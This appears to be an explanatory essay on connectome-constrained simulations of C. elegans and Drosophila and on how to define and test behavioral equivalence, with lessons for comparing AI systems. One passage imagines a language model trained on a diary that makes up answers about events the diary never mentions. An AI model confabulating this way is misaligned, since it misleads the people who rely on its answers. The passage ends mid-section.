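# What connectome-constrained models teach about testing behavioral equivalence of AI systems

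## What a connectome-constrained model is, and what matching an animal can mean

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they act on each other. A connectome-constrained model is a simulated network whose connections come from such a map and whose other properties are assumed or fitted to data. Neuroscientists have built such models of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and each time they have had to decide whether the model behaves like the animal. People who build AI systems face the same kind of decision when they ask whether a small model trained on a larger one's outputs matches it, or whether an agent acts as a person would. Worms and flies are useful for studying this decision because experimenters can switch chosen neurons on or off in the living animal and compare the results with the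 model.

In November 2026, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented a digital fly that walks and turns. 许 (2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that they had linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies.

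Realistic walking alone establishes little about a simulated fly, since Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, got realistic fly walking from a model with a worm's wiring. After a new fly connectome was released in September 2026, hobbyists posted virtual flies that played video games, which establish even less. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the ones whose code he could find, and most had no full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly admitted to overtraining it on a single music track, and it made little use of visual input. To judge what a simulation establishes, we need to know what the wiring contributes and what the modeler adds, and then define "like a fly" in a way that a model could fail to meet.

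### Making the map

A neuron holds a voltage across its membrane. In many neurons, once the voltage climbs to a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that releases a chemical transmitter at its synapses. An excitatory synapse pushes the receiving neuron toward its own threshold and an inhibitory one pushes it away, so modelers give each connection a plus or a minus sign. (Most worm neurons do not spike and respond in a graded way instead.)

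The fly map that most models use comes from the brain of one seven-day-old female. Microscopists cut the brain into sections about 40 nanometers thick and imaged each with an electron microscope. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how software aligned the images and traced every cell, other software detected the synapses, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting the tracing. The result has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. By comparison, the worm has 302 neurons and on the order of ten thousand synapses. The connectome released in September 2026, from a male fly, also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts it at over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

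These maps are good, but even their wiring is incomplete. In the female brain, only 44.7 percent of the detected receiving sites belong to a proofread neuron, because the finest branches are hard to attach to their parent cell. The synapse counts are therefore too low, although the maps include nearly all the large connections.

### What the wiring leaves out

Modelers usually treat a connection's strength as proportional to its synapse count, yet Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that a single inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Whether a connection excites or inhibits is also inferred, using software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a map of 172,433 cells without fitting anything and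 encountered a case where the prediction is wrong. In the living fly, a large neuron called APL inhibits the cells that store odor memories, but the software assigned it an excitatory transmitter, so in the model it excites them.

Most electrical synapses are missing as well. At these junctions current passes directly from one neuron to another, and the fly images are too coarse to show them, though the worm's connectome includes them. Without them, a model can fail to transmit an important signal. A fly's emergency take-off depends on a neuron called the giant fiber, which drives a motor neuron for the jump. The map has only 13 chemical synapses between the two, and in Minnick and colleagues' model the giant fiber did not activate the motor neuron. When they added a connection by hand, equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded.

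Then there is ongoing activity. Living neurons fire without any stimulus, whereas in a model where everything starts silent, inhibition has nothing to suppress. Minnick and colleagues stimulated DNa02, a neuron that steers the walking fly, in a silent network, and the drive to the legs on its own side rose. They repeated the test with a weak random input to every neuron and the drive fell, which is the direction seen in the animal. (On the left side the fall missed the threshold they had written down in advance by 0.004 spikes per second.)

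Electron microscopy also reveals little about molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists receptor types and ion channels among the things the method misses, and these determine how excitable a neuron is. A wiring diagram shows equally little about neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. For example, a thirsty fly extends its proboscis (feeding tube) when it tastes water, but the diagram does not show whether a fly is thirsty.

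### From a map to a running model

Each of these gaps becomes a number that somebody has to choose. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, chose one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and gave all 127,400 neurons in their fly brain the same settings. Two equations govern neuron *i*:

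$$T\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The input $g_i$ pulls the voltage up or down and fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage leaks back to rest more slowly, with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. It rises if the sender is excitatory and falls if the sender is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

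If a neuron receives 100 excitatory synapses from a single partner, one spike from that partner raises $g_i$ by 27.5 millivolts. The neuron's voltage rises by less, because the input fades while the voltage is still climbing. It peaks about 9 milliseconds later at −47.7 millivolts, below the threshold, and then falls. If a second spike arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, it adds to what is left, and the neuron fires about 3 milliseconds later. A single spike would be enough only if the partner made about 162 synapses onto the neuron, and most connections in the fly have fewer than ten. Neurons in this model therefore usually fire because many partners are active together or a few are active repeatedly.

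The 0.275 millivolts is the model's one free parameter, a number that the connectome does not supply and the modeler must choose or fit. The other settings came from earlier measurements and models. By contrast, FlyNet, a model of the fly's visual system, has 734 free parameters. It keeps the measured synapse counts fixed and learns these parameters by training on a motion-detection task. The parameters are the neurons' time constants and resting potentials and the factors that scale the synapse counts, according to *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026).

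Modelers also adjust connectome models by hand. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) could not represent the electrical coupling of 44 excitatory neurons in the fly's smell center, so it reversed the sign of their output instead. That left too few memory cells active to tell odors apart, so it multiplied another set of weights by eight. Such changes may be reasonable, but they come from the modeler and not the wiring map, and readers need to know about them before crediting the wiring with the result. *The cyborg fly* (2026) sets a useful precedent by listing every such assumption and letting users switch each one off.

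### Equivalence as a relation with four parts

A model can only be said to match an animal in a specified respect. Behavioral equivalence is best understood as a relation with four parts: a reference system, which the model is supposed to match; a set of inputs over which the match should hold; a measure of output; and an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match, which the tester fixes before the test. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave a formal version of this idea, in which one system simulates another if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same series of inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance.

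For example, Minnick and colleagues used neural activity as the output in one check of their model's sense of smell. The reference was the living fly, in which 5 to 10 percent of the odor-memory cells respond to a given odor. The inputs were simulated odors, and the measure was the share of those cells that fired. The margin was 3 to 15 percent, which the team set before trying any adjustment. The network as read from the map activated 68 percent of the cells and failed. After the researchers cut the output of one class of neuron to 0.15 of its original value, the median over eight odors was 6.8 percent, within the margin.

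But the eight odors ranged from 4.9 to 17.2 percent, so a tester who required every odor to pass would have recorded a failure. The inputs matter just as much. Each of the odors in the original pair excited five of the fly's smell channels. With an odor that excited twenty, the adjusted model activated 35 percent of the cells. "The model matches the fly's odor code" is true or false depending on parts of the claim that the sentence leaves unstated. (How to choose a margin, and how many trials it takes to show that a model lies within it, is a statistical problem with a section of its own below.)

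Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) argue in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that a model's adequacy depends on the quantity it is meant to explain, so even extensive biological detail does not make this specification unnecessary. They add that a detailed model can get that quantity wrong while a crude one gets it right.

### Four strengths of match

Even with all four parts in place, claims of equivalence vary in strength. The weakest claim is that the model's typical behavior, such as its average walking speed or usual response to sugar, matches the animal's. A video of a walking fly is evidence only for this weakest claim.

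A more demanding claim is that the model has the same distribution of behavior as the animal. Suppose eight in ten flies extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution. A model that always extends it matches the typical fly but never reproduces the behavior of the two in ten that don't. For nervous systems, the distribution is often the right target. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a three-neuron circuit can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. No model could then track a particular brain moment by moment for long, but it could stay within the range of what that brain might have done. As a workable standard, they suggest that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

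A still stronger claim is that the model and the animal respond in the same way to interventions, such as silencing a neuron or forcing it to fire. Shiu and colleagues tested two groups of sensory neurons in the fly's antenna, JO-CE and JO-F. Both connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. JO-CE does so through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78, so one would expect both to excite it. The model predicted that only JO-CE would do so strongly. The team confirmed this by activating each group with light in living flies and recording from aBN1.

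The strongest claim is that the behavior has the same internal causes in the model and the animal. In the model, JO-F neurons fail to activate aBN1 because they also excite three inhibitory neurons that suppress it. When those three are silenced in the simulation, JO-F activates aBN1. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in flies, so their experiment supports a match on one intervention but leaves the cause of the match as a hypothesis. It is a good hypothesis because silencing the same three neurons in flies would test it.

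### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two terms that many people use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the processes that generated them. An emulation also matches the outputs, but does so by reproducing the system's internal causes, down to a level of biological detail the modeler chooses. Similarly, a program that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory but not the currents in its circuits. The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, whose formal definition of emulation adds one condition to their definition of simulation, which is that the rule for moving from one internal state to the next must be the same in the emulation and the original system, up to a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

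Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like, and any model fitted to behavior alone may have the same problem.

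To make the distinction usable, they propose criteria for a "minimal brain emulation", arranged as a scale along seven dimensions that starts from pure simulation. Shiu and colleagues' model does well on some of them and does not address others.

| Dimension | Emulation end of the scale | Shiu and colleagues' fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Measured connectome, chemical synapses only |
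| Neurons included | Roughly the whole body | 127,400 neurons of the brain |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Excitatory or inhibitory |
| Plasticity | Full, with connections that grow and disappear | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Time resolution | Microseconds or faster | The scale of spikes |

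Zanichelli and colleagues also rated existing models of several species on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. The criteria are strict and may not all be necessary; they call it an unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A model could also meet every criterion and still be inaccurate. They treat faithfulness, how closely a model's predictions agree with the biological reference, as a separate quantity to measure, and they find that the field has no standardized criteria for evaluating it. Most tests so far assess whether a model predicts neural activity. They want tests to also cover behavior in a body and the response to controlled perturbations.

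## Worm models: choosing a behavior and measuring the match

Neuroscientists began with the worm because it is easy to map and keep. It is transparent, about a millimeter long, and matures in about three days. A hermaphrodite's offspring mostly share its genes, according to *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns*, so a laboratory can raise many nearly identical animals. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, after drawing the connections by hand with colored pencils, according to Scientific American.

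Forty years later, there is still no full worm model that the field accepts. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, the experiment with worm wiring in a fly's body, called earlier models of the worm's nervous system and behavior "largely unsatisfying". One reason is missing data. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, reports in *How We Know It's Working* that detailed electrical recordings exist for only about 7 of the worm's 118 classes of neuron. Microscopes can record many neurons at once, but researchers then have to match each glowing spot to a specific neuron. In eight public datasets, they identified an average of 34 to 110 of each worm's 302 neurons, depending on the dataset. The worm also makes more than 250 neuropeptides, signaling molecules that can act on cells beyond the synapse, and biologists know little about how most of them affect neurons.

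The other reason is that researchers have not agreed on what a full model would have to do. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, point out that no measurement captures everything a worm does under all conditions. Each group has therefore chosen a behavior and compared its model with the worm on that behavior, so what the model has shown depends heavily on the choice.

### Turning a crawling worm into numbers

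On agar gel, a worm lies on its side and sends waves of bending along its body. Friction is greater across the body than along it, so the waves push the worm forward. It reverses by sending the waves the other way. In an omega turn, named after the Greek letter, it curls its head around toward its tail and crawls away in a new direction.

Stephens and colleagues showed in *Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans* (2008) that a few numbers describe nearly all of these postures. They traced the worm's midline in video frames and measured its direction at 100 points from head to tail. Subtracting the average direction removes the effect of which way the worm happens to face. That leaves 100 angles, which we can write as $\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the position along the body. Since a worm bends smoothly, neighboring angles change together and most of the 100 numbers are redundant.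 The team calculated how the angles at every pair of points vary together and extracted the patterns that account for most of the variation (a principal component analysis). These patterns are the "eigenworms", and adding them up in the right proportions gives a close approximation to any posture:

$$\theta(s) \approx a_1u_1(s)+a_2u_2(s)+a_3u_3(s)+a_4u_4(s)$$

The shapes $u_1$ to $u_4$ stay fixed, and only the weights $a_1$ to $a_4$ change from frame to frame. Together the shapes account for about 95 percent of the variation in posture.

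The first two shapes are waves offset by about a quarter of a cycle. When the worm crawls, $a_1$ and $a_2$ rise and fall in turn, so the point $(a_1,a_2)$ travels around a circle, completing one lap for each wave that passes along the body. The rate of rotation gives the wave's frequency, and the direction shows whether the worm is crawling forward or backward. The third shape bends the whole body to one side, so $a_3$ becomes large during an omega turn.

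Models can match a worm's average speed and still behave differently from one another. Suppose three models always move at 0.2 millimeters per second. The first only crawls forward in a straight line and covers 12 millimeters in a minute. The second spends an eighth of its time reversing along its own track, so it ends the minute 9 millimeters from where it started. The third reverses just as often but makes an omega turn after each reversal, so it wanders over the plate. The rotation of $(a_1,a_2)$ distinguishes the first from the other two, and $a_3$ distinguishes the second from the third.

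Averages also leave out timing. A worm lays no eggs for about 20 minutes, then lays them for about 2. A model that laid the same number at even intervals would match the hourly rate but miss this pattern. Even matching the timing does not show what causes it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) reviews earlier models of how the worm switches between forward and backward crawling. One reproduces the seemingly random switching with a random process, and another with chaotic but deterministic dynamics.

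The surroundings matter too. Worms swim in liquid, crawl on dense gels such as agar, and show a full range of movements in between. In *Gait modulation in C. elegans*, Boyle, Berri and Cohen take this range as a sign that a single mechanism produces all of the movements. Testing a model only on agar covers a small part of the range.

### OpenWorm: a strict goal and few results

OpenWorm started in 2011. In *The OpenWorm Project* (2015), Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues set the strict goal of making simulated behavior "statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms" in comparable environments. Szigeti and colleagues planned to compare the simulated behavior with a database of tracked worms, which includes speed, the frequency of reversals and omega turns, and many other measurements for normal worms and many mutants.

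Szigeti and colleagues also discussed a version of the Turing test proposed by the computer scientist David Harel. An expert chooses the experimental conditions and the measurements, receives unlabeled data from a real worm and a simulated one, and tries to tell which is which. This test is attractive because the modeler does not choose the behavior. Its result is provisional, since a later expert may think of a measurement that distinguishes the simulation from the real worm. The test also covers only the behavior in the data, and the database included only worms browsing on a layer of bacteria. Szigeti and colleagues called identical behavior "necessary, but not sufficient", because a model without the worm's biology would have no variables that biologists could compare with their laboratory measurements.

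The project's best-known demonstration met a much lower standard, because the evidence for its similarity to a worm was a video. In 2014, OpenWorm put a simulation of the 302 neurons into a wheeled Lego robot. Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* describes how a sonar sensor replaced the neurons in the nose, and the motor neurons on each side of the worm controlled the robot's motor on that side. Stimulating the nose stopped the robot, touching its front or rear sensor changed its direction, and stimulating the food sensor made it go forward.

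The magazine was impressed that nobody had programmed instructions into the robot. But somebody had decided which sensor would drive which neurons and how neurons would drive the wheels, and had simplified the thresholds for firing. The robot could stop, go forward or go back, so a wrong design would often have given the right response by luck. With only a handful of responses and no run on scrambled wiring, we can't tell how much the worm's connections contributed. Wheels also rule out any comparison of posture. (OpenWorm later built a robot with nine jointed segments that moves like a snake, mainly for teaching.)

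By 2018 the simulated body was much better than the robot's, but Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, set the activity of the neurons by hand. Software then calculated the muscles' response, and a physics engine calculated how the contracting body moved through fluid. The neurons received no feedback from the body. The simulated worm's movement could not show that the connectome generates crawling, because the modelers had supplied the pattern. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail at this stage "inadequate for biological research". They next aimed to reproduce the worm's response to a tap on its dish, a switch from forward to backward crawling. This would have required a closed loop, in which the model's movements change what it senses next.

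The project did contribute the idea that a model should have to pass written tests. Modelers had rarely tested their models formally against experimental data, according to *Multiscale model validation with SciUnit* (2018). *Towards systematic, data-driven validation of a collaborative, multi-scale model of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Gerkin, Jarvis and Crook, 2018) applies a practice from software engineering, where programmers write small automatic checks that run whenever the code changes. Its checks compare the output of OpenWorm's models with experiments, at scales from parts of cells up to behavior, and the results are public.

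Only tests of a model's output bear on whether it behaves like a worm. Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2016), in *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, give examples of another kind of test from the project's code. One confirms that a worm model has exactly 302 neurons, and another that the neuron AVAL has 90 chemical synapses. These tests catch errors in copying the data, but a model that never moved could pass them.

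### OpenWorm's margins

The current plan is much more specific. OpenWorm's *DD010* specification (February 2026) sets a margin for each level of the model and forbids contributors from adjusting a margin after seeing the result.

| What the test compares | Reference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical behavior of single neurons | Recordings from about 7 classes | Within 20 percent |
| Activity across the network | Brain-wide recordings | Correlation above 0.5 |
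| Effect of switching off neuropeptides | Normal worms compared with a mutant | Correlation above 0.3 |
| Speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude of the wave, and type of gait | Database of tracked worms | Within 15 percent of the average |
| Effects of removing or silencing neurons | Published experiments | Right direction in at least 70 percent of cases |

OpenWorm's specification defined a match in detail, but when it was written, fifteen years after the project began, OpenWorm had no automatic way to check for one. It still had to create nearly all the scripts to run these tests, and the movement test also depended on an analysis toolbox that needed repair.

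The margins show how hard it is to define a good match. OpenWorm justifies the 15 percent margin for movement by the variation among real worms. The standard deviations of their speed, wavelength and amplitude are typically 15 to 25 percent of the average. But with that much variation, most real worms would fail the test. If the four numerical measures varied independently and followed a bell curve, between 4 and 22 percent of worms would fall within the margin on all four. The true share is probably higher, because the measures are related. The test makes more sense for a model's average over many runs, but then it would not measure the variation between runs, so a model whose runs were all identical could pass.

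The reference values also need checking. OpenWorm lists a wavelength of about 1.5 millimeters, a frequency of about 0.5 waves per second and a speed of about 0.2 millimeters per second. That wavelength is longer than the worm. A worm that did not slip would move forward by roughly one wavelength per cycle, so the listed wavelength and frequency imply a speed of about 0.75 millimeters per second, more than three times the listed speed. A crawling worm slips little on agar, so these numbers can't all describe normal crawling. If one of them is wrong, a model would have to crawl differently from a real worm to pass the test.

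### Evolved models of crawling

Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer chose a smaller target, forward crawling, and used a computer search to find values that the connectome does not supply. In their 2018 model, a circuit in the head could generate the crawling rhythm. Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer reused that model's muscles in *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion* (2021). They asked whether the motor neurons in the nerve cord along the worm's belly could produce crawling without help from the head.

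Their simulated body has 50 segments and bends in two dimensions, with 24 muscles on each side. Seven copies of one small circuit drive the muscles. The connectome is incomplete in this part of the worm, so the team based the circuit on a statistical summary of which types of motor neuron connect to which. Setting every property separately would have required about 300 free parameters, but the team reduced this to 44 by making the seven copies identical. The 44 include the strengths of the connections between motor neurons and, for the chemical synapses, whether each one excites or inhibits.

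To find the values they used a genetic algorithm. It begins with a population of random parameter sets, builds a worm from each and scores it. The better sets then pass on their values to the next generation, with some mixing and random change, and the cycle repeats. Part of the score rewards certain motor neurons for oscillating at the frequency at which real worms bend. If $f_j$ is the frequency of motor neuron type $j$ and $f_a$ is the animal's, the score includes the factor

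$$1-\frac{|f_j-f_a|}{f_a}$$

for each of two types. If the worm bends 0.5 times per second, a neuron oscillating 0.4 times per second contributes a factor of 0.8. Since the factors are multiplied, a model can't compensate for one badly timed type with a well-timed one.

Olivares and colleagues ran many searches and got an ensemble, a set of models with the same wiring and task but different fitted values. They kept the models that moved most like real worms. Several quite different configurations could crawl, and in the best ones the electrical synapses between different types of motor neuron helped coordinate the body.

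The search had already rewarded these models for bending at the right frequency, so the match on frequency is not evidence that they are right. Features of the crawl that the search did not reward are better evidence. An even stronger test would be to block the electrical synapses the models rely on and look for the loss of coordination that the models imply. The study did not cover reversals, turns or responses to the surroundings.

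A deeper limitation of choosing crawling as the behavior is that models can crawl forward by different mechanisms, so the test can't decide between them. Olivares and colleagues deliberately left out the worm's sense of its own stretching, and their models still crawled. Earlier models had crawled with feedback from the stretching body as their only source of rhythm. Olivares and colleagues set out to learn whether a nerve cord wired in this way could generate crawling. Their work shows that it could, but not that the worm's nerve cord does. Researchers are still studying the question. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) uses a new model body of 13 rigid rods and 12 pairs of muscles.

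Other models simplify the body so much that they can't reproduce many behaviors. *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* uses an ensemble of circuits taken from the connectome to model how a worm steers. It represents the worm as a single moving point and imposes the worm's rhythm as a sine wave with a period of 4.2 seconds, so the model can be tested on direction of travel but not on posture. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* includes all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses, but its test of behavior has no body. The test stimulates touch neurons and counts the worm as crawling if most of the neurons associated with crawling become strongly active. This checks whether activity reaches the expected neurons, but in a real body the same activity might produce either a smooth wave or a cramp.

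### BAAIWorm: brain, body and surroundings

Zhao and colleagues' *BAAIWorm* (2024) simulates more of the animal than these models do. It connects a detailed circuit of 136 neurons, each with a realistic shape, to a soft body in a three-dimensional environment. The simulation runs in a closed loop, so the worm's movement changes the concentration of attractant around it, which changes the input to its neurons. The simulated worm approaches the attractant along a zigzag path, as real worms do.

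The team first tuned the circuit so that the correlations between its neurons matched those in recordings from real worms, then trained the control of the body separately. Because the correlations were a target of the fitting, a good match there mostly means that the fitting worked. The zigzag path is a better test of the whole system, but the trained control of the body is partly responsible for it, and we can't tell from the path alone how much.

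Reaching an attractant is also a weak test. Real worms do it both by gradually curving toward the attractant and by making sharp turns more often when they are heading the wrong way. A model could use only one of these strategies and still arrive. Comparing the size and timing of its turns with those of real worms, using the posture measures above, would show the difference.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the model to see which parts mattered. According to OpenWorm's specification, removing all the electrical synapses disrupted the correlations more than removing the chemical ones. Removing the neurons' branches made the body twist and crawl poorly. Shuffling the positions of the synapses along the branches made the head and tail swing faster and the simulated worm move forward more slowly. These experiments show how the model works, but most of them, such as shuffling synapses, can't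 be done on a living worm, so they can't show that the worm works the same way.

OpenWorm nevertheless adopted all three as tests for its own future models. For the branches and the shuffled synapses, it cites only BAAIWorm's simulation as evidence for the expected result, so passing those two tests would show that a model agrees with another model.

### Testing by stimulation

A model fitted to correlations can get the causes wrong. Suppose neurons A and B are always active together. A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both, and the recording looks the same in each case. If an experimenter activates A alone and B responds, the last two explanations cannot account for the response on their own. Zanichelli and colleagues argue more generally that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and that targeted interventions are needed.

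In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of worms whose neurons respond to light. They watched the other neurons through a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons and gives the direction, strength and timing of each influence, and whether it excites or inhibits. The worm's 302 neurons form 90,902 possible pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately, so the atlas covers about a quarter of them.

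The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. Some neurons responded strongly to neurons they have no direct connection to. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in *unc-31* mutants, which can't release neuropeptides normally, and found that many of the unexplained responses depended on that release. Some of these responses took less than a second. Neuropeptides were carrying signals between particular neurons at about the speed of behavior, though biologists had tended to think of them as slowly adjusting a circuit's state. The wiring diagram doesn't show these routes. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

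This is a serious problem for any model that contains only the wiring, however well it crawls. It also provides a much better test than crawling, because the modeler can activate the same neuron in the model and compare the responses across thousands of neuron pairs. As a second test, the modeler can switch off neuropeptides in the simulation and check whether the responses change as they do in the *unc-31* mutant. OpenWorm's specification includes this comparison, and it is probably the most informative test on the list, since a model that produces the right activity through the wrong mechanism is unlikely to change in the right way.

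But the specification misdescribes the atlas as a set of correlations between neurons during spontaneous activity. The planned test would compare these with correlations from a 60-second simulation without stimulation. A correlation between A and B is the same in both directions, whereas a signal may travel from A to B and not back. A model could therefore reproduce the atlas perfectly when stimulated and still score poorly on OpenWorm's test. Stimulating the model's neurons one at a time, as the experimenters did, would fix the test.

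The connectome may still be useful for prediction even where it does not match the atlas. In the simplest comparison, researchers check whether pairs of neurons with many synapses between them also have strong responses. But a signal can also reach a neuron through several others, and its size depends on connection strengths that the connectome does not supply. Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and Jonathan Pillow have tried to account for both by fitting a model of the whole network to recordings from the worm. In their model, one neuron can influence another directly only where the connectome has a connection. The strengths of those connections are free parameters, and signals can spread over several steps.

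A connectome-constrained model with fitted connection strengths should be compared with two others. The first has the same number of connections, but in scrambled positions. If it predicts new recordings equally well, the accuracy comes from fitting the strengths rather than from the worm's particular wiring. The second allows connections between any two neurons. If it predicts much better, the connectome is missing important signaling routes, and neuropeptides are the obvious candidate. Even if the connectome-constrained model does well in both comparisons, its fitted strengths need careful interpretation, because where two neurons share both a synapse and a neuropeptide signal, the synapse's fitted strength will include the effect of both.

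All of this concerns neural activity, which still has to be linked to the worm's behavior. MIT News' *Cracking the code that relates brain and behavior in a simple animal* reports that a group at MIT has tracked the behavior of moving worms together with the activity of their neurons and released an atlas of how each neuron represents behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to use systematic stimulation to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They also caution that large-scale recordings from freely moving animals are still limited. For now, a worm model can be tested in detail on how its neurons respond or on how its body moves, but there are few data for testing whether it connects the two correctly.

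## The whole-brain fly model: counting correct predictions

Shiu and colleagues linked a fly model to behavior through a reflex short enough to trace from sense organ to muscle. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis. The brain map contains both the taste neurons that start this reflex and the motor neurons that carry it out. Walking would have been a poor choice because the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the legs are incomplete in this map. The team also tested the model on a second reflex, grooming the antennae.

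Shiu and colleagues reported that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. Bossard and colleagues repeat this figure in their review. But almost two thirds of those predictions come from a single experiment in which "no effect" was usually the right answer, so a rule that ignored the fly's brain, such as always predicting "no effect", would also have scored well.

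### From a taste neuron to a muscle

The model's main output is the firing rate of MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. Experimenters can see the rostrum lift in a living fly, so they can compare the model's output with the fly's behavior. The exact relationship between MN9's firing rate and the movement is unknown, but the team assumed that faster firing makes lifting more likely.

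They set the model's one free parameter to 0.275 millivolts per synapse because that value made MN9 fire at roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate when the sugar neurons fired 100 times per second. Since they fitted the model to this response to sugar, we can't count the response as a successful prediction.

The team modeled a neuron as inhibitory if the software that predicts transmitters assigned GABA or glutamate to more than half of its output sites. They modeled all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

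To run an experiment in the model, the team gives a group of neurons random spikes at a chosen average rate. They simulate one second of activity 30 times and average the results. To silence a neuron, they delete its output.

The team also used the model to predict how taste neurons called Ir94e, after a receptor they carry, affect the proboscis, and then tested the prediction in flies. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it, but nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. In the model, MN9 fired less when the team activated the Ir94e and sugar neurons together than when it activated the sugar neurons alone. When the sugar input was strong, strong activity in the bitter-sensing neurons stopped MN9 from firing, but strong Ir94e activity did not.

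The team then bred flies in which red light activates either the Ir94e neurons or the bitter neurons. They touched each fly's proboscis with sugar solution three times and counted the flies that extended it at least once. With a weak solution, activating either group of neurons reduced the response. With a solution twenty times as concentrated, activating the bitter neurons eliminated the response, but activating the Ir94e neurons did not. This is good evidence for the model, because earlier work had suggested the opposite and the flies also showed the difference the model had predicted between the two groups of neurons.

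### Feeding, water and grooming

For sugar, the team compared the model's predictions with their earlier results from flies for ten cell types. All ten responded to sugar in the model, as they do in flies. In flies, activating any one of the ten is enough to extend the proboscis, and the model reproduced this for eight. Five of the ten are also required for the response to sugar, so silencing them weakens it. The model identified three of those five, where a cell type counted as required if silencing it reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent. The model did worst on silencing, perhaps because the effect of silencing depends on how well the rest of the circuit can compensate.

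The model also predicted that activating the sugar neurons on one side of the head would make the MN9 on the opposite side fire more strongly. That fits earlier experiments in which flies curved the proboscis toward the side where they tasted food.

More of the new predictions came from simulating water taste. At input rates that made MN9 fire 40 times per second, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, with 250 in common. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues report in *A leaky integrate-and-fire computational model based on the connectome*, an earlier version of the paper, that MN9 barely responded when either the sugar or the water neurons fired 40 times per second, but responded strongly when both did. This suggested that a fly might use its sugar neurons even when drinking plain water. When the team silenced those neurons in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis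 to water.

They also tested eleven cell types inside the water pathway. The model predicted that six were required for the response to water and the other five were not. It was correct about five of the six and four of the five.

The results for bitter taste were mostly known in advance. Bitter substances suppress proboscis extension in flies, and bitter input suppressed MN9 in the model. Only two neurons in the model responded to both sugar and bitter. Similarly, none of nine sugar-responsive cell types reacted to a bitter mixture in earlier recordings.

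For grooming, the team activated 147 sensory neurons in the antenna and looked for neurons that could drive aDN1, a neuron that carries the grooming command out of the brain. They tested the 300 most active neurons and found four that could, besides aDN1 itself. Two belong to the grooming circuit that biologists had already described, and the other two had very weak effects. This mostly recovered a known circuit, but the team had not set the free parameter using grooming, so the result is a better test of whether the model works outside feeding. The prediction described earlier, that JO-CE neurons would activate aBN1 strongly and JO-F neurons would not, was new.

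### What counts as one prediction

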